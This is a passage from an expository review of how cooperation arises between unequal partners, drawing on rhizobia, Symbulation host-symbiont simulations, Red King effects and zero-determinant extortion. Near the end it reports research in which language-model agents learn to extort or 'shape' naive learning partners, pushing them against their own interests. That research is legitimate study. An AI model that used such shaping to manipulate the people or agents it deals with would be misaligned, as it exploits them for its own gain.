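Under one norm, stern-judging, observers approve of agents who help good agents and refuse to help bad ones, and condemn agents who do the reverse. With this norm, the learners cooperated widely and the two groups earned similar amounts. Smit and Santos then kept stern-judging within each group but used a simpler norm between groups, under which observers approve of all help and condemn all refusals. Some populations remained fair, but often only the majority received the benefits of cooperation. The two groups had the same abilities and differed only in size. Smit and Santos fixed the norms in advance, so neither group could change the standard observers used to judge it.

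Judging others also takes time and can go wrong. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Why Are We Moral?* with language models playing prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The agents collect plants, hunt, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parents' moral type. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern, kin-focused agents about relatives, and selfish agents only about themselves. Each run starts with two agents of each type, and the table shows in how many runs each type still had living members at step 80.

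| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce resources | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Selfish agents did worst overall, though not in every setting. They survived in 4 of 20 runs, compared with 12 for universal agents, but kin-focused agents died out in all eight runs with scarce resources or less communication. Selfish agents sometimes attacked each other because each expected the other to be a dangerous competitor.

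When agents could not see each other's types, universal agents survived in every run. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook potential allies for selfish agents and refused to work with them, an error universal agents cannot make because they help everyone. Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal agents do best when it is hard to judge others, and they cite limited communication as a second example. Their results do not support that example, because reciprocal agents survived three of those four runs and universal agents only two. With four runs per setting, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

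The simulation also cannot show how concern for others arises, because Zhou and colleagues wrote each agent's moral type into its instructions. The selfish agents failed partly because Zhou and colleagues defined them as having children but not caring for them, and newborns start with so little health that they usually need a parent to feed them. The types differed in whom they cared about, and Zhou and colleagues did not make any type stronger than the others.

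### How legumes sanction bacteria

Legumes such as peas and beans are in a very unequal partnership with rhizobia, soil bacteria that convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. The bacteria live in nodules, small lumps on the roots, where the plant feeds them carbon. As *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains, a plant picks up several strains from the soil rather than inheriting them from its parent. A strain that provides no nitrogen can therefore live off the plant while other strains supply the nitrogen.

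*Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* distinguishes two ways for a plant to deal with this. The plant can select partners by forming nodules mainly with certain strains, or sanction them later by sending less food to nodules that perform badly. Selection is unreliable on its own. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, bacteria can acquire the signals that let them into a root without being able to provide nitrogen.

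Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) studied how sanctions work in *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*. They gave pea plants pairs of rhizobial strains that were genetically identical except in how much nitrogen they fixed. One strain fixed nitrogen at the normal rate, one at about 30% of that rate, and one not at all. Nodules with the 30% strain contained fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also had the normal strain than when it had the strain that fixed none. The remaining bacteria in those nodules were also smaller, a sign of starvation. The plant's treatment of the 30% strain therefore depended on the other strain present as well as on how much nitrogen the 30% strain fixed.

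When good and useless bacteria shared a nodule, the peas could not single out the useless strain, so they sanctioned both. This makes it harder for a useless strain to escape sanctions by sharing a nodule with a good one.

Sanctions also depend on how much the plant needs its partners. In *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020) divided the roots of bean plants in two and put a mediocre strain of rhizobia on one side and a more efficient one on the other. The difference in nodule size between the strains disappeared when the plants also got nitrate, a form of nitrogen they can absorb directly, so at least by this measure the plants had stopped favouring the better partner. The mediocre strain did not simply gain from the weaker sanctions, because nitrate also reduced the energy reserves it stored.

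Legumes control the supplies to the bacteria in their root nodules, and some of these bacteria cannot leave. In peas, the bacteria that fix nitrogen swell into a form that can never live in the soil again, though others in the nodule do not change and may escape when it breaks down.

### Unequal agents and closed exits

Most of these simulations give every agent the same abilities, and Demir and colleagues note that research on social dilemmas usually does too. Studies they review found that people and agents cooperate less when the rewards are unequal. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few experiments that combine unequal power with partner choice. Twenty learning agents, ranked by fighting ability, compete for resources. In each round, every agent visits another, and the visitor and host each choose to be aggressive or to defer. Two agents that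 defer get 0.6 each, and one that defers to an aggressor still gets 0.4. If both are aggressive, the higher-ranked agent gets a prize *f* and the other gets nothing.

When agents met at random and *f* was low, they settled on a convention that avoided fights, such as hosts deferring to visitors. Once *f* passed 0.4, the top-ranked agents became bullies that were always aggressive. Near 0.7, the convention collapsed, leaving the top half of the ranking always aggressive and the bottom half always deferring.

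When agents could choose whom to visit, they learned to avoid the bullies, and most of the population kept the convention however large the prize was. At most about 20% of agents were bullies. Lower-ranked agents earned more than higher-ranked ones because they received more visitors. In a third version, rank depended on past earnings. Bullies that nobody visited then fell in rank, became more peaceful, attracted visitors and rose again, and over time everyone earned the same.

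The weaker agents' success depends on two features of this design. First, hosts cannot turn visitors away, but a host that defers earns at least 0.4 from each visit, so it gains even when the visitor is a bully. Choosing whom to visit would not protect an agent that lost something every time it was visited, like the exploited cooperator in Ueshima's game. Second, the bullies in the third version lose their power only because it comes from dealing with others. Foley and colleagues found that isolated bullies kept their power when rank was fixed.

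An agent that cannot leave may still be able to retaliate. In Ueshima's experiments without an exit, cooperation collapsed when one agent always cooperated, but it emerged in most runs when that agent copied its partner's last move. Retaliation alone may be less stable in larger groups. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) reports that learners that could only punish cooperated more for a time and then free-rode more, while learners that could also choose partners ended up cooperating more.

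Cleaner fish on coral reefs eat parasites off other fish, called clients, but sometimes cheat by biting the clients' mucus instead. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* describes how clients with access to several cleaning stations typically swim away when a cleaner cheats, while resident clients with only one station usually chase the cleaner. An agent that can neither leave nor hurt its partner has no leverage except its usefulness. The unconditional cooperator in Ueshima's experiments was useful to its partner throughout, but its partner exploited it when it had no way to leave.

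Usefulness protects an agent less when others can do the same job. *The interplay between satiation and temptation* describes an experiment in which vervet monkeys groomed a group member more when it alone could give them access to good food than when a second monkey could too. The 30% strain in Underwood's peas likewise got less from the plant when a better strain was present, although it could fix just as much nitrogen as before. Having many possible partners therefore helps an agent that wants to leave and hurts one that others want to replace. Russell's model allows for only the first effect, because every agent in it plays both roles. If only the stronger agent can switch, its partner has to be as useful as the best available substitute.

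## Hosts and symbionts whose reproduction is linked

A symbiont is an organism that lives in close and lasting contact with another species. Pea plants take in their bacteria from the soil, but other symbionts pass from a host to its offspring, which biologists call vertical transmission. Mitochondria, the parts of a human cell that supply its energy, spread only in this way. In horizontal transmission, a symbiont's offspring leave and infect other hosts, as a cold virus does.

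Vostinar and colleagues explain that vertical transmission should align the partners' interests, because the symbiont gains when its host has more offspring. Experimenters can rarely vary the rate of vertical transmission in living species over many generations. In *Suicide, Signals, and Symbionts*, Vostinar (2017) made this rate a setting in a simulation called Symbulation.

### How Symbulation works

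Each host and each symbiont has one heritable number, from −1 (fully antagonistic) to 1 (fully cooperative). A host can hold one symbiont and cannot expel it. Only hosts collect resources, so in terms of access the host is the stronger agent. With the default settings listed in *Symbulation*, an online overview, each time step (an "update") works like this:

1. The host receives 25 units of resources.
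2. A host with a negative value spends that fraction on defence, which uses it up. A host with a positive value gives that fraction to its symbiont.
3. A cooperative symbiont returns a fraction of what it was given, and the program multiplies the returned amount by 5. This synergy factor stands for the benefits of dividing labour. An antagonistic symbiont steals a fraction of what the host has left. If the host is defending itself, that fraction is only the difference between their two values.
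4. A host that has saved 100 units produces an offspring, which lands in a random place and kills any host already there. The vertical transmission rate is the chance that this offspring gets a copy of the parent's symbiont.
5. A symbiont that has saved 50 units sends an offspring to a random host. The offspring dies if that host already has a symbiont.

Offspring inherit their parent's number, sometimes with a small random change.

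In Vostinar's example, a host with a value of −0.3 receives 20 units and spends 6 on defence, which leaves 14. Its symbiont has a value of −0.8, which is 0.5 stronger than the defence, so it steals half of the 14. Each ends up with 7. The same rules give these results for other pairs that start with 20 units:

| Host's value | Symbiont's value | Host ends with | Symbiont ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
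| −0.3 | −0.8 | 7 | 7 |
| −0.3 | 0.5 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 35 | 5 |

The last two rows have the same host. Its symbiont gets three times as much by stealing as by cooperating, but the host gets seven times as much from a cooperator and so reproduces seven times as often. Let *v* be the vertical transmission rate and *p* the share of hosts that have no symbiont. Ignoring deaths, the number of new hosts a symbiont can expect to occupy per update is

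$$\text{cooperator: } 0.35\,v + 0.10\,p \qquad\qquad \text{thief: } 0.05\,v + 0.30\,p$$

Cooperation does better when *v* is more than two thirds of *p*. If half of all hosts are free, *v* has to exceed 33%, but if only one host in ten is free, 7% is enough. The share of free hosts changes as both populations evolve, so finding the actual threshold takes a simulation.

### The tipping point between parasitism and mutualism

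Vostinar started with random values and let the populations evolve at different rates of vertical transmission. At 0%, symbionts stole as much as they could and hosts spent about half their resources on defence. At 100%, hosts gave everything to their symbionts, which gave everything back and had nothing left for spreading horizontally.

At most rates in between, hosts still gave nearly everything, although their symbionts kept a share. This is worthwhile for a host as long as the symbiont returns more than a fifth, since the program multiplies the returned amount by 5. (Vostinar puts the break-even point at a tenth, which doesn't fit the stated rules.)

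Populations switched from parasitism to mutualism between about 7% and 11%. Averages in this range are misleading. At 9%, extreme parasites lived alongside mutualists in 17 of 20 runs and mutualists dominated the other three, but the average symbiont value was −0.286, which suggests mild parasitism.

At rates between 20% and 90%, whether mutualism became established also depended on whether the first symbionts were mostly parasitic or mostly cooperative, much as the history of Hamon's agents determined whether they farmed.

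When all hosts and symbionts started at 0, the symbionts died out at every vertical transmission rate below 100%. Neutral symbionts neither receive nor take resources from their hosts, so they don't have enough to spread horizontally. At a rate of 90%, one in ten host offspring is born without a symbiont, and its descendants never get one. After 50 generations, only about 0.5% of host lineages would still have a symbiont.

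Vostinar also replaced the synergy factor with an actual division of labour, in which each partner could process only one of two resources. Mutualism still evolved at high rates of vertical transmission. But when hosts could process both resources, they quickly evolved strong defences, and the symbionts went extinct at every transmission rate tested, from 0% to 90%. Vostinar left out 100% because hosts cannot get rid of their symbionts at that rate.

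### Local reproduction and damage in transit

Within a single species, cooperation usually evolves more easily when offspring stay near their parents, because cooperators then have other cooperators as neighbours. Vostinar tested whether this also holds between species by placing offspring next to their parents instead of at random. At a vertical transmission rate of 30%, local reproduction made the populations slightly less antagonistic, with an average value of −0.69 instead of −0.99. At 60%, it made them more antagonistic, with an average of −0.22 instead of 0.66.

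In Towards Data Science's *The Thin Line Between Parasites and Mutualists*, Vostinar recalls being sure this result was a bug until another laboratory published a mathematical model that predicted it. The proposed explanation is that hosts have a kind of partner choice even though they cannot expel a symbiont. A host with a bad symbiont reproduces slowly, and the offspring of a host with a better one will probably replace it. This works well only if the symbionts nearby are varied.

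At 60%, Vostinar found less diversity among neighbouring symbionts when reproduction was local. At 30%, where local reproduction did not reduce mutualism, diversity did not differ significantly. Vostinar and Ofria, in *Spatial Structure Can Decrease Symbiotic Cooperation*, attribute the loss of diversity to groups of close relatives purging their parasites. Verbruggen, El Mouden and colleagues, in *Spatial structure and interspecific cooperation*, also show mathematically that limited dispersal can hinder cooperation by reducing the choice of partners. The explanation is plausible, but Vostinar did not vary diversity independently, so low diversity might partly result from which symbionts won.

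Keeping offspring nearby can have the opposite effect if the distance they travel can evolve. Ledru, Garnier and colleagues (2022), in *Mutualists construct the ecological conditions that trigger the transition from parasitism*, simulated hosts and symbionts without vertical transmission. At the start, all the symbionts were parasites, and both they and their hosts scattered their offspring widely. Some hosts and symbionts evolved to cooperate and to keep their offspring nearby. The offspring of cooperative hosts then tended to meet those of cooperative symbionts, which had much the same effect as vertical transmission. These clusters of mutualists produced so many hosts that competition for space increased, and hosts in areas full of parasites lost that competition. Parasites survived alongside the mutualists by continuing to scatter their offspring.

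Horizontal transmission may also damage symbionts, because they have to leave the shelter of a host. In *Dirty Transmission*, Schregardus, Wiser and Vostinar gave symbionts a second heritable trait, their efficiency at using resources, and made mutations more common in offspring that spread horizontally. Raising the chance of mutation in these offspring from 10% to 50% made symbionts more cooperative at vertical transmission rates between 30% and 60%. Parasites depend on horizontal transmission, so more of their offspring arrive with defects. The extra mutations made little difference at lower rates, where vertical transmission is too rare to rely on, or at higher rates, where symbionts seldom spread horizontally.

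Mutualism needed higher rates of vertical transmission here than in Vostinar's first experiments, probably in part because the synergy factor was 2 and a host had to get back half of what it gave. Loss of efficiency only partly explains why symbionts became more cooperative, because they did so even when the extra mutations affected only their cooperation value, as long as every horizontal offspring mutated.

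### Partners that can no longer live apart

A symbiosis is obligate for a partner that cannot survive or reproduce without it. Johnson, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Endosymbiosis or Bust*, studied how such a relationship might begin. Their symbionts started outside the hosts, with a neutral value of 0 and no tendency to infect. They could collect their own resources, so neutral symbionts were not doomed as they had been in Vostinar's experiment.

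Many symbionts evolved to move into hosts. In the most favourable setting, about five lived inside hosts for every one outside. Whether they helped their hosts depended on the supply of resources. When hosts received 500 units of resources per update and free-living symbionts received 50, the symbionts inside hosts became parasites, with an average value of −0.77. When both received 500, the average was 0.29.

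In some of these settings, Johnson and colleagues also traced the ancestry of the most common symbionts and found that most of the mutualists had parasitic ancestors. Mutualism did not evolve when symbionts could interact with hosts only from outside and so had no vertical transmission.

Symbionts in that simulation could always survive alone. In *Endosymbiotic mutualism can constrain host diversity and evolved complexity*, Kelley, Hillary and colleagues (2026) used a version of Symbulation in which symbionts could lose this independence. Hosts and symbionts were small computer programs that earned resources by computing logic functions, and more complex functions earned more. Each organism could get credit for only one function in its life. Kelley and colleagues built the mutualism in, so a symbiont had to help its host whenever both computed the same function and could not help otherwise.

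Hosts without symbionts evolved complex functions in every run, but hosts with mutualists stayed at the simplest level in 48 of 50 runs. The simulation's rules may explain the difference. An organism normally executes 16 instructions per update, and a matching symbiont gives its host the equivalent of 48 more, making it four times as fast. A host that switches to a function worth twice as much loses this help and earns about half as much overall. When Kelley and colleagues doubled the rewards for complex functions, roughly cancelling this loss, only two of 50 host populations stayed at the simplest level.

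The mutualists soon lost the ability to reproduce horizontally. In the two runs where hosts switched functions anyway, the symbionts also lost the ability to compute their original function. They remained inside their hosts as what Kelley and colleagues call "vestigial organelles". They no longer helped their hosts, but they still passed from parent to offspring because carrying them did no harm. Some real hosts have lost their organelles altogether, as the microbe *Monocercomonoides* has lost its mitochondria.

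When Kelley and colleagues removed all the mutualists partway through some runs, the hosts rapidly evolved complex functions. The constraint also disappeared if hosts could perform several functions, because they could keep the simple one for the partnership and add others.

Johnson, Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *Saved by the Symbiont*, found a similar trade-off when mutualists protected hosts from periodic disasters. Unprotected hosts soon went extinct, while protected hosts survived but evolved complex functions less often when disasters were frequent or always fatal. Killing the same numbers of hosts at random did not reduce complexity in this way, which suggests that the need to keep a matching symbiont limited the hosts' evolution. When disasters came only every 200 updates and killed half of the unprotected hosts, many populations gave up the protection for functions that earned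 more.

### Management in the Game of Life

In Symbulation, the programmer decides which partner is the host. *Evolution of Symbiosis in the Game of Life* (Turney, 2022) examines whether one partner comes to dominate when the rules give neither a special role. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours.

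Turney evolved starting patterns, or seeds, by having them compete in pairs on the same grid. The seed that grew more won. About once every 200 births, the program fused two seeds side by side, and they then competed and reproduced as a unit. Turney ran this 40 times, for 100 generations each.

Turney coloured one partner in a fused seed red and the others blue, and tracked which cells had mixed ancestry. The red partner counted as a manager if it had the leading role in more of these mixed cells than the blue partners did, and otherwise as a worker. Turney defined management as exactly one manager with at least one worker, and mutualism as every partner growing more in the combination than when run alone.

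In one example with three partners, the manager had the most control and lost the most, gaining about 9 cells in the combination when it would have gained 79 alone. One worker also did worse, gaining 7 cells instead of 50. Only the other worker benefited, gaining 4.3 cells instead of 3.

Over the generations, seeds became better at winning, and a growing share of fused seeds had a manager. The evidence for mutualism is weaker. Mutualism's share rose clearly in generations 50 to 100, by about 0.09 percentage points per generation, but over the whole run the trend was indistinguishable from zero. Turney argues that the early generations are noisy, and they may be, but choosing the later half after seeing the data makes the result less convincing.

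Management resembles domestication in that one partner has more influence over what grows. But a manager in Turney's model does not control the other partner's reproduction, because the program copies the fused seed as a whole. Hosts in Symbulation come closer to controlling it. At a vertical transmission rate of 100%, the host controls the symbiont's food supply, and the symbiont ends up reproducing only when the host does. Kelley's symbionts could no longer reproduce in any other way, so they depended on their hosts as completely as broilers depend on farmers. Unlike a farmer, the host cannot choose which of its symbionts to breed.

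### Aligned interests without concern

Linked reproduction can lead two partners to help each other without either responding to the other's condition. In the basic version of Symbulation, a symbiont cannot observe its host, and a single number sets how much it gives or takes. A symbiont with a value of 1 returns everything it receives, whether its host has almost enough resources to reproduce or none at all. Cooperative symbionts become common because they leave more copies when their hosts reproduce.

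A symbiont can reproduce successfully without being well provided for. At 100% vertical transmission, the symbionts spread with their hosts but kept no resources for themselves.

Vertical transmission also gives the symbiont a stake in its host's success, but the host benefits from the symbiont only through what it returns. Hosts that could process both resources therefore shut their symbionts out. The arrangement makes the weaker partner useful to the stronger one but does little to make the stronger one look after it.

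For learning agents, the equivalent would be to copy policies in pairs. Hamon and colleagues copied any agent that earned enough reward. An experimenter could instead copy a successful stronger agent and, with probability *v*, its weaker partner too. Weaker agents would then spread by helping their partners earn reward, even if they earned somewhat less themselves. For the stronger agent to benefit from helping the weaker one, the experimenter would have to reverse the rule and copy the stronger agent only when its partner had done well.

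Learning could undo the effect of this reversed rule. A stronger agent rewarded only for its own food would still learn to stop feeding a useless partner, even if the generous policy would have left more copies. Copying in pairs would have a more lasting effect if agents also inherited their reward functions. Selection might then favour stronger agents whose reward includes the partner's condition, because they would keep feeding the partner as they learned. If the coupling weight in the surviving reward functions had risen above zero, linked reproduction would have produced final concern. Symbulation's hosts and symbionts cannot represent such concern.

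## How speed of adaptation and commitment decide who gains

Symbionts usually pass through many generations within one host's lifetime, so they can evolve faster than their host. This speed helps in a contest, because a parasite that evolves quickly can get past each new defence. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect. But when both partners gain from a relationship, their interests may still conflict over how the gains are divided, and then the slower side can end up with more. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) named this result in *The Red King Effect*.

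### A game of insisting and yielding

Suppose two partners each choose whether to insist on the larger share or yield it. If both insist, each gets 0. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. If both yield, each gets 1. Against a partner that insists with probability *q*, insisting earns 2(1 − *q*) on average, while yielding always earns 1. Insisting therefore earns more only if the partner insists less than half the time.

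Suppose both learners start by insisting 70% of the time, and the faster one can change this by 8 percentage points a round while the slower one can change it by only 1. At first, yielding is better for both, so after three rounds the faster learner insists 46% of the time and the slower one 67%. Since the faster learner now insists less than half the time, the slower one does better by insisting and starts to do so more often. The faster learner keeps yielding because its partner still mostly insists. In the end, the slower learner gets 2 and the faster one gets 1.

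If both start at 30%, each does better by insisting. The faster learner passes 50% first, and the slower one then does better by yielding. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann explain that slow evolution lets a species commit to a threat because it can't change its behavior quickly. Slowness can also commit a learner to yielding, as it does here.

Which side has the overall advantage depends on the payoff each partner gets when both yield. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, report that in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model the slower side wins from more starting points if this payoff is above 1, and the faster side does if it is below 1. At 1.5, insisting is the better choice only if the partner insists less than a third of the time. A learner so slow that it hardly moves therefore wins if it starts out insisting more than a third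 of the time, which is true of two thirds of its possible starting points. At 0.5, the threshold rises to 60%, and the same learner wins from only 40% of them.

Veller and colleagues also found that these results can reverse over time. They simulated small populations with occasional mutations, which can move a pair of species from one arrangement to the other. After 50 generations, their results resembled Bergstrom and Lachmann's. After 50,000, the slower side did better when the payoff for both yielding was 0.5 and worse when it was 1.5. This happened when a population was slow because selection on it was weak or because it was small. Longer generations and rarer mutations made almost no difference in the long run. In large populations under strong selection, the reversal would take too long to matter.

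The number of partners can also matter. In a related model, Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects in mutualisms*, found that a slow host could dominate when it alone interacted with many fast symbionts, but the symbionts could dominate when each of them also interacted with many hosts.

### Erratic learners and slow price-setters

A learner can also hold out for a better deal by being erratic. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) studied pairs in which one player responded less reliably to differences in payoff. One of their games resembles the game of insisting and yielding. A player gets 1.5 if only its partner does a job, 1 if both do it, 0.1 if it does the job alone, and 0 if neither does.

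When the noisier player is working alone, it would lose only 0.1 by stopping, and it stops 45% of the times it reconsiders. The more sensitive player then usually takes over the work, since a payoff of 0.1 is better than 0. Once the noisier player is getting 1.5, joining in would lower its payoff by 0.5, and by Couto and colleagues' formula it joins in only 27% of the times it reconsiders. It therefore spends more time in the arrangement it prefers and earns more overall. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the more sensitive player does better because it defects more consistently.

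Even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can earn more by learning slowly if the players earn money while they learn. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast their pricing algorithm learns. The algorithms always end up at the low, competitive price. In one example, cutting the price gains a firm 1 if its rival's price is high and 2 if its rival's price is low. A firm that cuts quickly therefore gives its rival a stronger reason to cut too, which ends the profitable period sooner. Against a rival with a learning rate of 1, a firm did best with a rate of about 0.91. If cutting gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, cutting quickly no longer has this drawback, and faster learning is always better.

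### How slow hosts enslave fast symbionts

Frean and Abraham (2004), in *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations*, showed how far a slowly adapting partner can exploit its advantage. In their model, a host and a symbiont each choose how much to help the other, from 0 to 1. Each unit of help lowers the giver's payoff by $c$ and raises the receiver's by $b$, where $b > c$. The host can make its help depend on the symbiont's, giving $H_0$ if the symbiont does nothing, $H_1$ if it helps fully, and an amount in between if it helps partially.

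Each extra unit of help costs the symbiont *c* and brings it $b(H_1 - H_0)$ in return, so a symbiont that adapts quickly will help as much as it can if

$$H_1 - H_0 > \frac{c}{b}$$

and will otherwise stop helping. The best plan for the host is to give nothing to idle symbionts and just over *c*/*b* to those that help fully. Frean and Abraham call such a host a miser. If help costs 1 and is worth 3, the miser returns just over a third of a unit. The host earns almost 3 − 1/3 = 2.67, and the symbiont earns barely more than 3 × 1/3 − 1 = 0. If both had helped fully, each would have earned 2.

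Frean and Abraham tested this in a simulation of 100 hosts with 25 symbionts each. Symbionts competed and reproduced inside their host for 25 generations per host replacement. They could not leave, and each new host started with random symbionts, so none of the cooperation came from vertical transmission. Misers took over the host population, and nearly all the symbionts came to cooperate unconditionally. After about 20 host generations, the symbionts were earning less than a tenth of what the hosts earned.

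The hosts had to respond to each symbiont individually. When they responded only to the average behaviour of their symbionts, cooperation collapsed on both sides, because a symbiont that stopped helping lost almost nothing. Hosts could exploit the symbionts' labour even when the symbionts did not respond to them at all.

In *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013) tested whether the difference in speed was necessary. They simulated 40 hosts with 20 symbionts each, again with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. When hosts and symbionts evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times faster, hosts gained on average more than ten times as much as symbionts. Once its symbionts cooperate unconditionally, a host that adapts quickly can gain in the short term by giving nothing, but the symbionts then stop cooperating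 too. Slow evolution keeps hosts from taking this gain.

Frean and Abraham expect real hosts to be less miserly, because a symbiont that can leave may find a better host and a miserly host may support fewer symbionts. However, hosts could evolve barriers to leaving, and Frean and Abraham suggest the walls around rhizobia in root nodules may partly serve this purpose.

The symbionts still gain slightly from the relationship, so it counts as mutualism. The miser feeds them only because feeding makes them work, which is a minimal form of instrumental concern. A host with final concern could act differently under the same payoffs. Each further unit of help would lower the host's payoff by 1 and raise a symbiont's by 3, so a host with a coupling weight above one third would help fully. Giving more than a partner's work requires is therefore better evidence of final concern than merely keeping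 the partner working, as long as the extra help doesn't benefit the host in some other way.

### Fixing the relation between two payoffs

The miser is an extreme case of a much wider class called zero-determinant strategies. A player who uses one in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered these strategies in 2012, and the name comes from the algebra in their proof.

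Hilbe and colleagues give a simpler proof. Let *x* be 1 if the first player cooperated in the last round and 0 if it defected, and let *p* be the probability that it cooperates in the next. Call the players' payoffs in the last round $g_1$ and $g_2$. The first player picks constants α, β and δ and follows the rule

$$p - x = \alpha g_1 + \beta g_2 + \delta$$

The left side is the change in the player's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. Over any number of rounds, these changes add up to between -1 and 1, so their average shrinks towards zero as the rounds accumulate. The average of the right side must then shrink to zero too, which fixes the relation between the average payoffs. The constants have to keep *p* between 0 and 1, so a player can impose only some relations.

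In the game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, the first player can cooperate with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. This strategy follows the rule with $p - x = (g_1 - 2g_2)/7$, so the first player earns twice as much as its partner over a long game. Hilbe and colleagues call this extortion. The partner still does best by cooperating every time, as it does against the other two strategies in this table. The payoffs shown are for a partner that always cooperates.

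| How often the first player returns cooperation | First player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always (tit-for-tat) | 2 | 2 |
| 5/7 of the time | 2.29 | 1.14 |
| Just over 1/3 of the time (the miser) | Almost 2.67 | Barely above 0 |

Other zero-determinant strategies, called equalizers, fix the partner's payoff regardless of what the partner does. Extortion spreads poorly within a single large population, because two extortioners hold each other to a payoff of 0. It does better between two populations, where extortioners never play each other.

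Extortion works only if the victim gives in. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) points out that a player could resist by punishing extortion if it understood that the extortioner might change its policy. People often give in when the extortioner is a computer. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes laboratory games in which extortionate programs outscored generous ones when play lasted long enough and participants knew they were playing a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Participants may have seen no point in punishing a program to change its behavior.

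### Steering a partner that learns

Agents can also learn to extort. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) trained agents to account for how their partners learn. Against naive learners, which treat the other agent as a fixed part of the world, these agents learned policies close to zero-determinant extortion.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) ran a similar experiment in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, using two copies of a small language model. One copy, the naive learner, updated after every 20 rounds, while the other, the "shaper", updated after every 100 and was trained to maximise its total reward over that longer period. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper averaged 3.96 a round and the naive learner 0.1. Two naive learners playing each other got about 1 each by defecting. A victim of zero-determinant extortion can always get at least the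 payoff for mutual defection. The naive learner got less than that, so the shaper had led it away from its own best reply. In games where the players' interests were closer, shaping raised their combined reward.

Two agents that can both extort may end up cooperating. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that adapted to their partner within a game of 100 rounds, while training changed their networks more slowly across games. The fast adaptation made them easy to extort, and an agent trained against a frozen copy of such a partner learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. This was possible because they could still influence each other, whereas the extortioners in Hilbe's analysis follow fixed rules and hold each other to a payoff of 0. A stronger agent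 that its partner cannot influence would not be under this pressure to cooperate.

McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, extended zero-determinant strategies to stochastic games, where the world changes from step to step. One agent, the "enforcer", chooses a target relation between the two long-run payoffs. Let $\Phi = \alpha r_1 + \beta r_2 + \delta$ measure how far one step's rewards depart from that relation. The enforcer needs a policy and a function ψ that satisfy

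$$\Phi(s, x, y) = \psi(s, x) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s', x')] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(s_0, x_0)]$$

for every state *s* and every pair of actions, *x* by the enforcer and *y* by its partner. Here $s'$ and $x'$ are the next state and the enforcer's next action, $s_0$ and $x_0$ are the first ones, and γ is the discount factor. The function ψ works like a running account that carries each departure forward until a later step can offset it. Over the whole game, the terms on the right cancel and the payoffs keep to the target relation.

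McAvoy and colleagues trained neural networks to make the two sides of this equation as close as possible, rather than to maximise the enforcer's own reward. An enforcer trained to equalise payoffs learned something close to tit-for-tat after playing 100 random opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In another game, each player got 2 if both cooperated mildly but only 1.5 if both cooperated fully, because the extra help took more from their payoffs than it added. The enforcer's policy made mild cooperation the partner's best choice.

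McAvoy and colleagues also paired an enforcer with a selfish learner in a game where most steps earned nothing. Average payoffs rose for both. In some runs, however, payoffs stayed low because the selfish learner failed to find the cooperative policy, even though that policy would have earned it more.

Whether this influence benefits both agents depends on the target, which the enforcer alone chooses. If the target is equal payoffs, the partner can raise its own payoff only by raising the enforcer's equally. Under extortion, the partner also gains by cooperating, but most of the gain goes to the enforcer. Under an equalizer, the partner cannot improve its payoff. An enforcer trained for its own reward would have reason to choose extortion against a partner that gives in. McAvoy and colleagues treat equal payoffs as fair only in games where neither agent has a built-in advantage, so their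 results do not show what target would be fair for unequal agents.

### Which kinds of capability these models include

In Bergstrom and Lachmann's model, the two sides differ only in how fast they adapt. In zero-determinant strategies, one player commits to a rule and has to keep to it while the other adapts. The shapers add foresight, because their training rewards them for how their actions later affect a partner's learning. Garcia Segura's shaper also updated less often than its victim, so its success could come from foresight, slowness or both. Giving a naive learner the shaper's slow update schedule, but not its foresight, would help to separate the two effects.

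Most of these models leave out the other advantages a stronger agent might have, such as extra actions, better information or a supply of replacement partners. They also leave out bargaining power from the ability to do damage, and the advantage of moving last when agents share a resource. Frean and Abraham's hosts do have the further advantage that each deals with 25 symbionts that cannot leave.

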